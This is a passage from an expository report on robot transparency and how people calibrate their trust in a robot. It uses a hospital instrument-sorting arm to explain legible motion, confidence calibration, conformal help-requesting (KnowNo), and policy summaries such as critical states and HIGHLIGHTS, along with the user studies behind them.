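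This is a reason not to force a robot to use only its teacher's vocabulary. The formal definition has the same weakness, because it measures the robot's representation only against the human's. If the arm learns that a certain pattern of glare means a tool will slip, adding glare to a representation that already includes sterility lowers its alignment score from −0.1 to −0.2, however many drops this prevents.

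In their 2024 review, Bobu and colleagues reply that alignment should run in both directions. When the robot's representation is more complete, it can teach the person by showing labelled examples, and over time the two can arrive at a representation that neither had alone. Schut and colleagues' chess study suggests that such teaching is possible, at least for four of the world's best players on positions chosen to illustrate the concepts. They did not set out to show that ordinary practitioners could learn this way.

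The technician might well learn to spot the glare if the arm showed her ten tools that slipped and ten that didn't. She should still test whether glare predicts slips in a fresh batch before relying on it, because the arm found that pattern in its own data, just as it found that sterile instruments are long.

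## Transparency about the robot's state, intentions and confidence

Even if the arm uses the same concepts as the technician, she needs to know what it is about to do with the part in its gripper. Transparency means disclosing what the robot is doing, what it intends, what it can do and what it is unsure of, while explanation means giving reasons. A screen that reads "clear clamp, right tray, 60%" shows what the arm has recognized, where it is heading and how likely it is to succeed, but gives no reasons. The 60% is enough for the technician to decide to check the clamp, since checking is worthwhile whenever success is less than 90% likely. She would need to know why the estimate is low to work out which other parts might cause the same trouble.

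In *Dave…I can assure you …that it's going to be all right …*, Israelsen and Ahmed (2017) use the term "algorithmic assurances" for features that designers program into a system to calibrate its user's trust. They distinguish these from the "hard" assurances that engineers produce for certification, which users often can't relate to. They also argue that supervisors delegate tasks partly to avoid dealing with the details, so transparency should focus less on how the machine works than on whether it can do the job as the supervisor intends.

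Disclosing uncertainty is sometimes safer than giving reasons. Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, imagine an analyst whose software identifies military vehicles from images. If a vehicle has a camouflage pattern the software has never seen, an explanation of its classification may be meaningless, but a report of high uncertainty would still warn the analyst. In another case, the software confidently misidentifies a vehicle because it has learned to rely on camouflage, and only an explanation would reveal that reliance.

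### What a robot can disclose, and to whom

Designers often classify what a robot discloses using the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014. The model is based on an older account of situation awareness as perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

| Level | What the robot discloses | On the sorting arm's screen |
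|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its present state, goal and intended action | "Holding clamp, moving to right tray" |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it is working under | "Right tray because the wrapper is torn" |
| 3 | The outcome it expects, and how uncertain that is | "60% chance of a correct placement" |

Level 2 is what this report calls explanation. The levels are different kinds of information, not degrees of quality, and a robot can offer level 3 without level 2, as in the 60% example.

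The model concerns an operator at work, but other people need information too. IEEE 7001, a standard the engineering body IEEE adopted in 2021, distinguishes five groups: users, the wider public (including bystanders), safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. It defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for each group, written so that an assessor can test whether a system reaches them. For users, the levels start with documentation and interactive training. At higher levels, the user can ask why the system just did something or what it would do in a given situation. Investigators need a record of what happened before an accident, and certifiers need to know how the developers verified the system.

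A hospital or regulator still has to choose a level of transparency, because the standard doesn't set one level for every robot. A robot could also score well for one group and badly for another. For example, a complete log of every joint angle would help an investigator but not the technician with a clamp in front of her.

### Showing intent through movement

A robot's movements reveal information whether or not its designers planned it. Roboticists call a movement predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) compare predictable movement to the handwriting people use in a diary, and legible movement to the more careful handwriting they use when someone else has to read it.

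They assume that observers expect efficient movement. If $C[\xi]$ is the cost of a path $\xi$, such as its length, then

$$\text{predictability}(\xi) = e^{-C[\xi]}$$

and the most predictable path is the cheapest one. For legibility, suppose the robot started at $S$ and has reached $Q$. The observer compares how efficient the movement so far would be for each possible goal $G$:

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) \propto \frac{e^{-C[\xi_{S \to Q}] - V_G(Q)}}{e^{-V_G(S)}}\,P(G)$$

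Here $V_G(Q)$ is the lowest cost of getting from $Q$ to $G$, and $P(G)$ is how likely the observer thought that goal was beforehand. The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal $G^*$ over the movement, with a weight $f(t)$ that counts early moments more:

$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \xi_{S \to \xi(t)})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}$$

Suppose two trays stand 20 cm apart, 50 cm in front of the gripper, and the arm is heading for the right-hand one. The cost is path length in units of 10 cm, and both trays are equally likely at first. The table compares a straight path with two paths that are each made of two straight segments and bend 25 cm out from the start.

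| Path to the right tray | Length | Predictability relative to the straight path | Probability of the right tray at the 25 cm mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 51 cm | 1 | 59% |
| Passing 10 cm further right | 55 cm | 0.69 | 73% |
| Passing 45 cm further right | 103 cm | 0.005 | 86% |

When a robot arm reaches for the right one of two trays, the straight path is the most predictable, but halfway along it an observer can barely tell which tray the arm is going to. Swinging wide to the right makes the goal clearer, because that would be a poor way to reach the left tray. This path is more legible but less predictable, because it is also a less direct way to reach the right tray. Whether legibility and predictability conflict depends on the scene. With three trays in a row, the straight path to the middle one is also the most legible, since bending either way would suggest one of the others.

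The third path shows a flaw in the model. The legibility formula gives it a high score, but a technician who saw the arm swing half a metre to one side would probably reach for the stop button. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore set a limit $C[\xi] \le \beta$ on the path's cost. In their experiments in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), legibility rose significantly within such a limit, but beyond it the movement became confusing and people were significantly less confident that they knew the robot's intent.

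To test whether legibility and predictability differ in practice, the researchers showed 432 people videos of reaching movements. Participants identified the goal earlier and more accurately from the legible paths, though the effect was small. They rated the predictable path as closer to what they had expected when the mover was a human or a simple dot, but not when it was HERB, a two-armed robot. In a follow-up, five people imagined five different movements for HERB. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The formula works only if its cost function matches what people expect, and people expect different things from an unfamiliar robot.

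Pagliarani and colleagues propose estimating people's expectations from data instead. People demonstrate how they would like the robot to move, and the system then favours movements that nobody interrupts. This avoids guessing a cost function. However, a person who trusts the robot too much also doesn't interrupt it, so a lack of interruption is weak evidence that the person expected the movement.

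Recent work on learned policies uses the same formulas again. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) applies them to networks that generate a movement by refining random noise step by step. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticizes an earlier generator of this kind for requiring the amount of exaggeration to be tuned by hand and for not accounting for how ambiguous the scene was.

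There is fairly strong evidence that legible movement conveys a robot's goal, but how it affects calibrated trust is less clear. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, reports that predictable and legible motion improved performance in a physical collaboration and increased trust and comfort. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) lists other work with similar effects on trust and perceived safety. Legible movement shows the technician which tray the arm is going to, but not whether that is the right tray or whether the part will slip on the way. It helps her catch a wrong choice sooner, but she could also overtrust the arm if she takes the clear movement as a sign of competence.

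### Showing that the robot can't do it

A robot can also use movement to show that it is stuck. Simply failing is often uninformative, because the robot may stop before anyone can tell what it was trying to do. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, had the robot act out the rest of the task with the parts that could still move. For example, if a cup is too heavy to lift, the gripper stays on the cup while the elbow rises.

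The robot finds this movement by solving

$$\xi^* = \arg\min_{\xi}\; c(\xi; x_f, x_d) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_t \|\xi_{t+1} - \xi_t\|^2 \quad \text{subject to}\quad \phi_{ee}(\xi_t) = x_f$$

The gripper got stuck at $x_f$ and should have reached $x_d$. The constraint holds it at $x_f$, and the path must also avoid collisions. The cost $c$ is low when the elbow, shoulder and base move the way the gripper would have moved, and the sum penalizes jerky movement. The robot makes the attempt quickly, returns more slowly and repeats both motions three times. Kwon and colleagues chose this pattern after testing speeds and repetitions on separate groups.

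In the main study, 120 people watched videos of five impossible tasks, such as lifting the cup or opening a locked cabinet. Half saw the new movements and half saw the robot repeat its failed action. Among those who saw the new movements, 95% ranked the correct goal first, compared with 60% of those who saw the repeated action. Those who saw the new movements also ranked the true cause of the failure higher, on average second among five candidates rather than third.

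Participants also rated the expressive robot as more trustworthy, although both robots were equally unable to do the task. That may be reasonable if they valued a robot that makes its limits obvious, but it would be a mistake if they concluded that it could lift more. The ratings don't distinguish between these two reasons.

The method covers only tasks in which the gripper can't get where it needs to go. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that it can't express failures of grasping or perception, which are the problems the arm has with clear plastic. The robot must also detect that it has failed, so the method can't help when the arm wrongly registers that it has found the edge of a clamp.

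### How a robot estimates its own competence

For those failures, the robot needs an estimate of its chance of success before or during the attempt. Its confidence is calibrated if, among all the items for which it displays 80%, it succeeds with 80%. Testers often group attempts by stated confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{success rate}(b) - \text{mean confidence}(b)\big|$$

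where $n_b$ of the $n$ attempts fall in group $b$. If the arm displays 95% for 100 items and gets 90 right, and displays 60% for another 100 and gets 70 right, its error is $0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.10 = 7.5\%$.

A useful confidence display needs a low calibration error, but it also has to show which items the arm is more likely to fail on. An arm that displayed its overall success rate of 90.8% for every item would have a calibration error of zero, yet users couldn't tell which items were riskier.

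#### Simulated outcomes

A robot can estimate how well it will do a task by simulating it first. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), a robot simulated each journey across a grid 100 times before setting out. A program compared the rewards above an acceptable minimum with those below it and turned the result into one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good". The label reflects both how often the simulated journeys failed and how badly.

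The method is part of the factorized machine self-confidence framework, which also covers whether the robot has understood the task and whether its model of the world is accurate. Those factors matter because any error in the simulator carries over into the rehearsal. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) treats a robot's self-confidence as useful only if it reflects how well the robot's models, data and assumptions fit the task. In Conlon and colleagues' grid, the simulator followed the same rules as the world. A hospital arm would need a simulator that accurately models how clear plastic slips, and engineers who had one could probably have used it to train the arm not to drop the plastic.

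A robot can learn a simulator from its own experience. Draper, an American engineering organization, describes a simulated surveillance drone that used a learned model to forecast, before a mission, how well it would collect data without being detected. Draper presents this as a way to build trust but reports no test with people.

#### Ensembles

Another approach is to train several copies of a network and treat their disagreement as uncertainty, as in the chair-assembly study. This mainly detects what Tomsett and colleagues call epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the situation itself, and more training data doesn't remove it. If the robot sees a new kind of clamp, the copies may disagree, and more demonstrations would help. If the edges of a familiar clamp don't show in the image, the copies may all rate the same positions as equally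 likely, and the robot needs a better view, which it can get by turning the clamp under the lamp.

The technician can't tell from a bare "60%" which of these she is facing. According to Tomsett and colleagues, people tend to use "sure" or "confident" for the first kind and "chance" or "probability" for the second, so the wording of a display can mislead her even when the number is right.

The copies in an ensemble can also all make the same mistake. If they were all trained on steel, they may confidently agree on a wrong answer about plastic. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, found something similar when they queried a language model 20 times with different examples in the prompt. In some scenarios the model never chose the correct option, so the ensemble gave that option a probability of zero. The ensemble also took 20 times as much computation as a single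 query.

#### Learned failure detectors

A third option is to train a smaller network to predict failure from the policy's internal activity, using runs people have labelled as successes or failures. This suits vision-language-action models because their action probabilities, like those of any cloned policy, aren't estimates of success.

Researchers have begun to test how reliable those probabilities are. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that averaging a model's confidence over several paraphrases of an instruction improved calibration. Confidence was often most reliable after the robot had made some progress on the task, so a supervisor may not get a reliable warning before the gripper closes.

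The 2026 study of calibrated latent probing, mentioned earlier, trained detectors of this kind. Its real arm failed in 64% of runs, so a detector that raised an alarm on every run would have been right 64% of the time. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of a detector. The failure rate also affects the share of alarms that are genuine. If a detector catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of successful runs, 94% of its alarms on that real arm would be genuine. On an arm that succeeds with 95% of steel tools, the same detector would raise 45 genuine alarms and 95 false ones per 1,000 tools, so only 32% would be genuine. A technician who found that two alarms in three were false might soon stop checking them.

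All three approaches can fail under new conditions, when the technician most needs them. A smear on the lens, for example, can degrade the detector's input as well as the policy's. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend checking confidence against observed accuracy, including in trials with noise, obstructed views and conditions outside the training data. They also recommend a simple, recognizable fallback for when the robot leaves validated conditions. The robot's confidence can still be wrong in situations nobody thought to test, but a fallback limits the consequences.

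### Asking for help when several actions remain plausible

In KnowNo, a system by Ren and colleagues, a language model proposes four possible next steps for a robot, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a confidence score. These scores are unreliable, so KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method, to turn them into a set of options with a known chance of including the correct one. If the set contains only one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

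The threshold comes from $N$ earlier scenarios in which people have labelled the correct option. For each, the system calculates $\kappa_i = 1 - \hat f(x_i)_{y_i}$, which is high when the model gave the correct option a low score. The user chooses an acceptable failure rate $\varepsilon$. Then

$$\hat q = \text{the } \lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil\text{-th smallest } \kappa_i, \qquad C(x) = \{\,y : \hat f(x)_y \ge 1 - \hat q\,\}$$

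Suppose the technician has labelled 99 instructions to the sorting arm and accepts a failure rate of 10%. The formula picks the 90th smallest value. If that is 0.80, the arm keeps every option with a score of at least 0.20.

| Option | "Put the forceps away" | "Put the clamp with the others" |
|---|---|---|
| Left tray | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Right tray | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Inspection tray | 0.04 | 0.12 |
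| Something else | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| What the arm does | Uses the left tray | Asks: left or right? |

The example leaves out one option to keep the table short. For the clamp, an arm that always chose the top option would have gone to the left tray without saying anything.

The method relies on the assumption that the new scenario is just like the old ones. Its $\kappa$ is therefore equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking of all 100 values, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This argument doesn't require the scores to be accurate. A poor model takes more of the person's time, because the system asks for help more often, but it doesn't cause more errors. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which has a strong bias towards certain answer letters, the plans still met their target of 85%, but the system asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

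#### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is an average over scenarios. If 80% of the work is metal and the robot's set of options includes the correct one for 98% of metal items but only 58% of plastic ones, the average is still 90%. It is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 examples, about one calibration set in twenty would give a true rate below roughly 85%. Ren and colleagues address this variation by using 400 examples and a stricter threshold, so that the target holds for 99% of calibration sets. Labelling the examples took them about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for sequences.

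The central assumption is that old and new scenarios are independent draws from the same distribution. The guarantee no longer holds if the hospital buys different clamps or the technician starts phrasing her instructions differently, and the calculation will not show this. Ren and colleagues also assume that the person answers correctly, the text given to the model describes the scene properly, and the robot can carry out the chosen action.

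The last assumption failed noticeably in their own kitchen test. With a target of 85%, the robot chose a correct plan in 87% of trials but completed only 76% of the tasks. Without help, it would have planned correctly in 62% and completed 51%. In a test with toy food, where the target was 75%, it completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% without help. But it asked for help at least once in 92% of trials, so it could hardly be left unattended.

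Even when every assumption holds, the technician could easily misread the guarantee as meaning that the arm is right 90% of the time when it acts without asking. Suppose that, out of 100 items, the arm asks about 40 and its options leave out the correct one for 10. If all 10 are among the 60 it handles alone, it is right on only 50 of those 60, or 83%, which is below her threshold for checking. Her answers raise the overall rate, so the arm's success rate on the items it handles alone can be lower. A more useful display would give the success rate for those items, measured separately for metal and plastic.

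### What disclosure does to reliance and workload

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested whether people directing unmanned vehicles relied on software more appropriately when it gave them more information about its recommendations. The software sometimes recommended the wrong plan because it lacked information the operator had. Some displays showed only the plan, others added the reasoning, and others also added the projected outcome and its uncertainty. With more information, operators were better at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones. Their trust also rose, but their workload and response times did not.

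This is encouraging because the researchers measured correct reliance, not just trust. But each level included the information from the levels before it, so the fullest display also gave reasons and forecasts, and its benefit can't be attributed to disclosing uncertainty alone.

Conlon and colleagues tested the effect of the forecast on its own. They recruited 155 people online to get a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters. Participants could let the robot drive itself, steer it by hand or abandon the journey. They began each task with 5 bonus points and lost all of them if the robot fell into a crater, 3 if they gave up and a tenth of a point for each manual move. Before some journeys, the robot reported its confidence.

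Accurate reports led to significantly fewer failures than no report. People steered more when the robot reported low confidence and let it drive when confidence was high. With accurate reports, they also gave up more often, so part of the fall in failures may reflect abandoned journeys instead of completed ones. Giving up can be sensible, since under this scoring it beats letting the robot continue if the robot's chance of success is below 40%. The reports didn't significantly change how much people said they trusted the robot, whereas better driving by the robot raised trust a great deal. The study didn't measure workload.

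Participants whose robot chose its confidence reports at random also tended to follow them, which is the most worrying result of the experiment. People can overtrust a confidence display just as they can other automated systems, and participants in this study had little way to check it before a journey began.

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) describes related experiments in which people supervised simulated delivery robots. Those who received two kinds of report on the robots' self-confidence completed more deliveries and reported slightly higher trust. The paper interprets the small increase in trust as a sign of reasonable calibration. The increase in deliveries is better evidence of this, because trust could also have risen only slightly if people had mostly ignored the reports.

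Results like these support Israelsen and Ahmed's view that designers should calibrate people's behaviour rather than their reported trust. They cite a 2003 experiment in which feedback about a system's performance raised reported trust without a matching change in behaviour. That advice is sound for a single, stable task. But a technician who only follows the display has no protection when it is wrong, like the people given random reports. She needs some idea of how often the arm succeeds, so that she questions a "95%" on clear plastic.

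How much the robot discloses also matters on a long shift. If the worker takes 3 seconds to read the screen, reading it for each of 200 items takes 10 minutes. An arm that displayed its confidence only when it was below 90% would interrupt her for just the 40 plastic items, which would take 2 minutes. She would then learn to treat a blank screen as a sign that the arm was right, but the screen could also be blank because the self-assessment had crashed or because a dirty lens had made the arm confidently wrong. A small light showing that the self-assessment is running would rule out a crash, but she would still have to check a few of the items the arm was sure about to detect a problem like the dirty lens.

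## Explaining a learned policy by showing selected behaviour

Checking a few items at random will expose a fault eventually, but it can take weeks. Suppose one instrument in 200 arrives in a torn wrapper, and the arm always puts these instruments in the clean tray. If the technician checks ten items a day, she will wait 20 working days on average before she checks a torn one. Meanwhile, she sees about 200 correct placements, each giving her more reason to trust the arm.

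A designer can select the moments that reveal most about a robot arm's policy and show them to a user before she relies on the arm. Researchers call such a selection a policy summary. She sees how the arm acts in situations she might not otherwise see for months, and works out how it would act in similar ones. What she learns depends on how the designer chooses the examples.

### Critical states

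In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) propose showing people what a robot does in critical states, the situations where its own policy implies that the choice of action matters a lot. They observe that in most situations it hardly matters what a robot does. A car on an empty highway can speed up a little or drift slightly to one side without consequence, but a car has to slow down at once if the one in front brakes hard.

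They define a critical state in two ways. One definition uses entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choice of action is:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log_2 \pi(a \mid s)$$

A state is critical if the entropy of the policy's action choice in that state is below a threshold $t$. With four possible actions, a policy that chooses each 25% of the time has an entropy of 2 bits. One that chooses a single action 97% of the time and the others 1% each has an entropy of 0.24 bits.

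This only works if the policy acts randomly when the choice doesn't matter. Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a policy that always takes the same action even when another is just as good, and then every state looks critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for randomness to the reward:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\right]$$

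Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The policy gives up the bonus only where acting at random would reduce its reward by more than the bonus adds.

The other definition uses Q-values, the returns the robot expects from each action. A state is critical if the best action is much better than the average one:

$$\max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \bar{Q}^\pi(s) > t$$

where $\bar{Q}^\pi(s)$ is the average Q-value of all the actions open to the robot. If four actions have Q-values of 10, 2, 2 and 2, the average is 4 and the gap is 6. If the values are 10, 9, 10 and 9, the average is 9.5 and the gap is only 0.5. With a threshold of 3, only the first state is critical. Huang and colleagues found this definition more reliable, because a policy can collect the randomness bonus without really varying what it does. For example, if a simulator cuts every excessive steering command down to the same limit, the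 policy can choose at random among excessive commands and still turn the wheel by the same amount.

Neither definition works well for a purely cloned policy. Such a policy has no Q-values, and its entropy may be low only because its demonstrators all did the same thing. If the technician always lays forceps with the rings to the left out of habit, the arm will learn a strong preference for that orientation even though it doesn't matter.

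#### Choosing ten examples

The most critical states are often near-duplicates, such as successive moments of the same near miss. For a driving experiment, Huang and colleagues ran each policy for 10,000 time steps and kept the 1,000 most critical states. They sorted these into ten groups with k-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each state to the nearest of ten centres and moves each centre to the average of its group. Viewers then saw what the policy did in the most critical state from each group.

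The researchers measured the distance between states using the output of the network's last hidden layer, so states that the network represents similarly fall into the same group. This grouping removes duplicates, but it could also remove distinctions a person would want to see. If the sorting arm's network barely separates clear plastic from steel, both could fall into one group, and the technician might see only the steel.

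#### How to read them

The viewer compares the examples with her own idea of what is critical. She can find three kinds of error.

| Error | Example from driving | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | The car in front brakes and the robot speeds up | The policy registers that the choice matters but makes the wrong one |
| False positive | The robot treats it as vital to stop at an empty crossing | The policy has learned the wrong idea of what matters |
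| False negative | No example shows a red light | The policy may not have learned that it must stop for one |

Any of these could be a reason not to use the robot. If she does use it, the examples also help her decide when to step in. She can leave the robot alone in situations she doesn't consider critical, and in critical ones that resemble an example where it acted correctly. She should take over in a critical situation unlike any of the examples.

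Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a car whose critical states include red lights, pedestrians on a crossing and empty crossings. One person declines to ride in it because it stops at empty crossings, which is clearly a mistake. Another accepts the ride but gets ready to take over whenever someone crosses the road away from a crossing, because none of the examples showed that.

### Two tests of critical states

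The first experiment examined how people react to each kind of error. It used the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball. The researchers assembled sets of critical states by hand so that each set contained at most one error. They divided 72 people into six groups. Five groups saw a set of critical states, and the sixth read only that the policy wins 95% of the time. Everyone then looked at six game situations and said whether they would take control in each.

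People who saw a wrong action trusted the policy less, were less willing to deploy it and thought it needed more help than people who saw a correct set (p < 0.0001 for each). False positives and false negatives did not significantly change any of these ratings. People who saw them took control slightly more often, but that difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.11). With only about 12 people per condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the policy the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple.

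Many people also took over unnecessarily. Participants agreed that two of the six situations were critical, and those who saw the correct set had watched the policy handle similar situations properly. Almost half of that group still chose to take control. They did so somewhat less often than people who had read only the 95% figure, so the examples may have helped a little.

The second experiment used trained policies in a simulator where a car steers past slower traffic. Policy A had 10,000 rounds of training and policy B had 3,000. Each of the 60 participants saw both policies in one of three ways: ten critical states per policy, ten random states per policy, or a minute of continuous driving. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine situations, seven of them critical.

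Of the three groups, only the people who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from policy B than from policy A (p = 0.001). They also tended to favour policy A on the questionnaire, but the effect on reported trust was not significant. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) summarizes the experiment as showing that critical states produce an appropriate level of trust, a stronger claim than these results justify.

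It is also unclear how much less people should have trusted policy B. It crashed once every 640 time steps, and policy A once every 700. An observer counting crashes would need about 1.3 million time steps of each policy to tell those rates apart reliably. The researchers considered policy A better because policy B failed in a few simple situations that policy A had learned to handle, and those are the failures a supervisor most needs to anticipate. But the main analysis pooled the seven critical situations, so it doesn't show whether people reserved their takeovers for the ones where policy B would fail.

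People who saw the critical states of either policy were also less inclined to take over from it than people who saw random states or continuous driving, which could be harmful. This may have been good calibration for policy A, but the neat set of examples may have reassured people about policy B even though it still had gaps. Nobody in either experiment drove or played, so the answers are predictions about reliance rather than measurements of it.

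### Summaries of important moments

In the same year, Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed a similar way to help people choose between agents and decide when an agent needs their attention. Their system produces short video clips, first demonstrated with the game Pac-Man. *From Actions to Words* (2025), which uses these summaries as a baseline in its own user study, gives the formula for a state's importance:

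$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

The system runs the agent in simulation and keeps a fixed number of clips. When it meets a state more important than the least important one it has kept, it replaces that clip with one of the new state. Each clip includes the moments before and after the important state, so the viewer sees how the agent reached that state as well as what it did. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one it has kept, which leaves room for less important but different moments.

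The formula measures the gap between the best action and the worst, where Huang and colleagues used the average. The two measures can disagree.

| Q-values of the four actions | Best minus average | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 10, 9, 10, 9 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10, 10, 10, 2 | 2 | 8 |

In the last row, three actions are fine and one is disastrous, as when a car driving beside a cliff can do almost anything except turn towards the edge. The HIGHLIGHTS formula scores this state as highly as one with a single good action, while the critical-states formula scores it only a third as highly. HIGHLIGHTS is therefore better for someone who wants to know whether the robot will avoid a rare catastrophic move, because it considers the worst action. But it will also pick out many moments that any half-competent robot gets right.

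*I Don't Think So* (2021) notes that two agents may act alike at the most important moments, such as escaping from danger, even though one is much better overall. Summaries of those moments then look similar, and a viewer can't tell which agent to prefer. The paper proposes summarizing the situations where the agents disagree instead. This would suit a technician whose robot arm has just been updated, since she would see only the items that the new version handles differently, but she would not see mistakes that both versions make.

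*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* argues for choosing moments by other criteria in addition to differences in value, and for showing sequences as well as single moments. Critical states and HIGHLIGHTS are still used as reference methods. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers both and describes researchers who add saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the agent.

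### Demonstrations chosen for the viewer

The methods above rank states by their importance to the robot and leave viewers to draw their own conclusions. Designers who can model how people infer a robot's aims from its behaviour can instead choose examples that lead viewers to the right inference.

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, reverse the usual roles in inverse reinforcement learning, so the viewer infers the robot's reward function. Let $\theta$ be the weights in that function, such as how much the robot values speed compared with distance from other cars. They assume the viewer updates her belief about $\theta$ by Bayes' rule after each example, as a robot usually does after each demonstration.

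The system then searches for the traffic situations in which the robot's behaviour would most strengthen the viewer's belief in the true weights. The viewer learns far more from seeing a car cut in front of another than from seeing a car alone on the road, where a cautious car and an aggressive one would both stay in lane at the speed limit.

The difficult term is $P(\xi \mid \theta)$, how likely the viewer thinks a path $\xi$ would be if the robot had the weights $\theta$. A perfect reasoner would reject any weights that would produce even a slightly different path. One example was enough for such a viewer to identify the robot's weights, since every other set the researchers considered would have made the car drive slightly differently. Real people can't see such small differences. The model that worked best assumed that viewers reject a set of weights only if its path would look clearly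 different from the one they saw.

In online tests, people picked the car's path from four options. Those taught with the best model did significantly better than those whose examples were chosen as if they reasoned perfectly (p = 0.025), but not significantly better than those who saw random examples. The number of examples made no measurable difference.

The car had two strategies in each type of situation, such as merging in front of another car or behind it. The most useful finding was that people who had seen only one strategy were worse at predicting the other than people who had seen neither. Those who had seen one apparently concluded that the car always used it. When the researchers made sure that the examples covered every strategy, people taught with the best model predicted better than those who saw random examples, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, without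 correction for multiple tests). A badly chosen example can therefore be worse than none. If the technician sees the arm turn two plastic parts under the lamp, she may assume that it turns every plastic part.

#### Choosing what will surprise her

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took account of what the viewer already expects. (This is Michael Lee of Carnegie Mellon University, not the Lee who wrote about trust with See.) Their example is a delivery robot that loses 3 points for crossing mud and 1 point for each move. It first makes two extra moves to go around some mud. The viewer can infer that the penalty for mud is at least 2 points, but she might think it is 10.

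The system therefore looks for a situation where she would probably guess wrong. If the only way round the mud takes four extra moves, she may expect another detour, but the robot drives straight through because the mud's 3-point penalty is less than the 4 points it would lose on the extra moves. She now knows that the penalty for mud is between 2 and 4 points. To find such situations, the system samples reward functions she might think the robot has, works out the path she would expect under each, and picks the demonstration that rules out the most candidates.

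The researchers tested this with 216 people, who watched robots in three grid games and then predicted their routes in new layouts. On hard layouts, people who had seen the surprising demonstrations got 44% right, compared with 37% for people who had seen demonstrations chosen by an older method. On easy layouts they got 83% right, compared with 90% for the older method. The overall difference was not significant, and the surprising demonstrations took more mental effort. The researchers suspect that the first few demonstrations were too far from what people expected. Across all groups, people were less confident on the harder layouts, where they made more mistakes, so they had some sense of the limits of their understanding.

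In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) added tests. After a few demonstrations, the viewer predicts the robot's route in a new layout. If she gets it wrong, she sees the right answer, then a simpler demonstration of the point she missed, and then takes further tests until she gets one right. The system updates its model of her beliefs after every answer.

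Among 206 people, those taught this way made predictions with 43% less regret than those who only watched demonstrations, even though the typical number of demonstrations and tests was the same. Regret is how far the predicted route fell short of the robot's best route. Most of the benefit came from the harder of two games. People who received tests and corrections without the extra demonstrations fell in between and did not differ significantly from either group.

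But the people who had learned more did not rate their understanding any higher, so a technician's feeling that she understands the arm is a poor guide to whether she needs more examples. Asking her to predict what the arm will do with the next five items would be a better test.

### Contrast and negative examples

Testing improves learning partly because people discover what the robot would not do. Serena Booth and colleagues at MIT and Harvard argue that people need to see this directly. According to the World Economic Forum's *How to help humans understand robots*, they used theories of how people learn concepts to review 35 papers on teaching between humans and robots. One of those theories, variation theory, holds that people grasp a concept through repetition, contrast, generalization and variation. Researchers often show a robot doing the same task repeatedly, which gives people little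 contrast. Booth says people also need "negative examples to understand what the robot is not", and that these are very rare in the field.

After watching the arm place forceps correctly ten times, the technician still can't tell whether it is responding to their shape, material or wrappers. If she then sees it place the same forceps correctly when the wrapper is intact and wrongly when it is torn, she knows the arm is ignoring the tear, because nothing else has changed.

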